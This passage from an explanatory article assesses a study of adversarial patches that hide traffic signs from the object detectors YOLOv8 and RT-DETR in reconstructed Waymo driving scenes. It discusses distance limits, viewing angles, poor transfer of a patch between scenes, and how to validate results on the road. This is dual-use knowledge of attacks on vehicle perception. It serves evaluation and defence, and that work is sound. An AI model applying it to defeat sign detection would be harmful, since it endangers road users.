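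Even the agreement within a group could hide errors, because it compares success rates, not individual pictures. If a real patch and a rendered one each succeed in 60 of 100 pictures, the agreement is 100%, although the two may give the same result in as few as 20 pictures. The researchers had matched pairs and could have counted how often both gave the same result.

The distances are a bigger limitation for road signs. The nearest group is under 1 m and the farthest is everything over 3 m, where the reconstruction is already least accurate. The researchers suspect that small errors in the reconstruction and the camera position matter more when the object covers fewer pixels. They therefore treat the comparison as a calibration and rely mainly on near and medium distances. A sign at the 18 m braking point would cover far fewer pixels, unless the camera had a much longer lens.

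### Signs in Waymo's recordings

The researchers also rebuilt 28 driving scenes with traffic signs from Waymo's public dataset and tested hiding attacks on two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. For each scene they varied nine settings, such as the camera's distance, its height and its sideways angle to the sign. They tried 91 values of each setting, with three random variations of each value. This gives 2,457 views per scene and almost 69,000 in all, more than a team could practically photograph on the road.

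The attack gain, meaning the failures beyond those on the clean sign, was positive under favorable conditions but fell off faster than in 59 scenes built around single objects, such as a bench or a suitcase. The researchers attribute this to smaller signs, more oblique views and busier backgrounds. The envelopes were also lopsided. The sign stands at the roadside, so the anchor view isn't head-on, and moving the camera in only one direction makes the sign more oblique. The two detectors reacted differently to the same changes, so a patch that hides a sign from both in the anchor view may stop working at different points for each.

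These results show the shape of the envelope better than its size, because the paper plots them as curves with distance given as a multiple of the anchor distance. A reader can't tell whether the attack reached 10 m or 40 m. The comparison with real photographs also doesn't carry over directly, because it used a different kind of attack (targeted misclassification) on a classifier instead of detectors, mostly at much shorter distances.

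The researchers varied one setting at a time, but in a real approach the distance, the angle and the sign's position in the picture all change together. A reconstructed street could show such an approach, since the recording it is built from includes the vehicle's route. Testers could render the patched sign along that route and calculate results for each distance bin and for the whole track. They could then put the printed patch on the actual sign, with permission and the road closed, drive the same route and compare the rendered and real results bin by bin.

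In another experiment in the paper, the researchers designed a patch for an object in one scene and applied it to objects of the same kind in other scenes. Its success rate fell almost to that of a clean object. This was a targeted attack on everyday objects, so the result may not hold for traffic signs. If it does, a patch designed from photographs of one street corner could succeed there and fail at the next, which a road test at a single site wouldn't reveal.

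Reconstructions also leave out many of the important factors described in earlier sections. They don't model changing light, weather, motion blur or flaws in the print, and the tests covered only camera models, without a tracker or brakes.

Rendered pictures are of little use for testing production cars, because an outside tester usually can't feed them into the car's software and has to put something in front of its camera instead. Showing the pictures on a television can't replace the drive either if the system works only while the car is moving, as in the car that Morgulis and colleagues tested.
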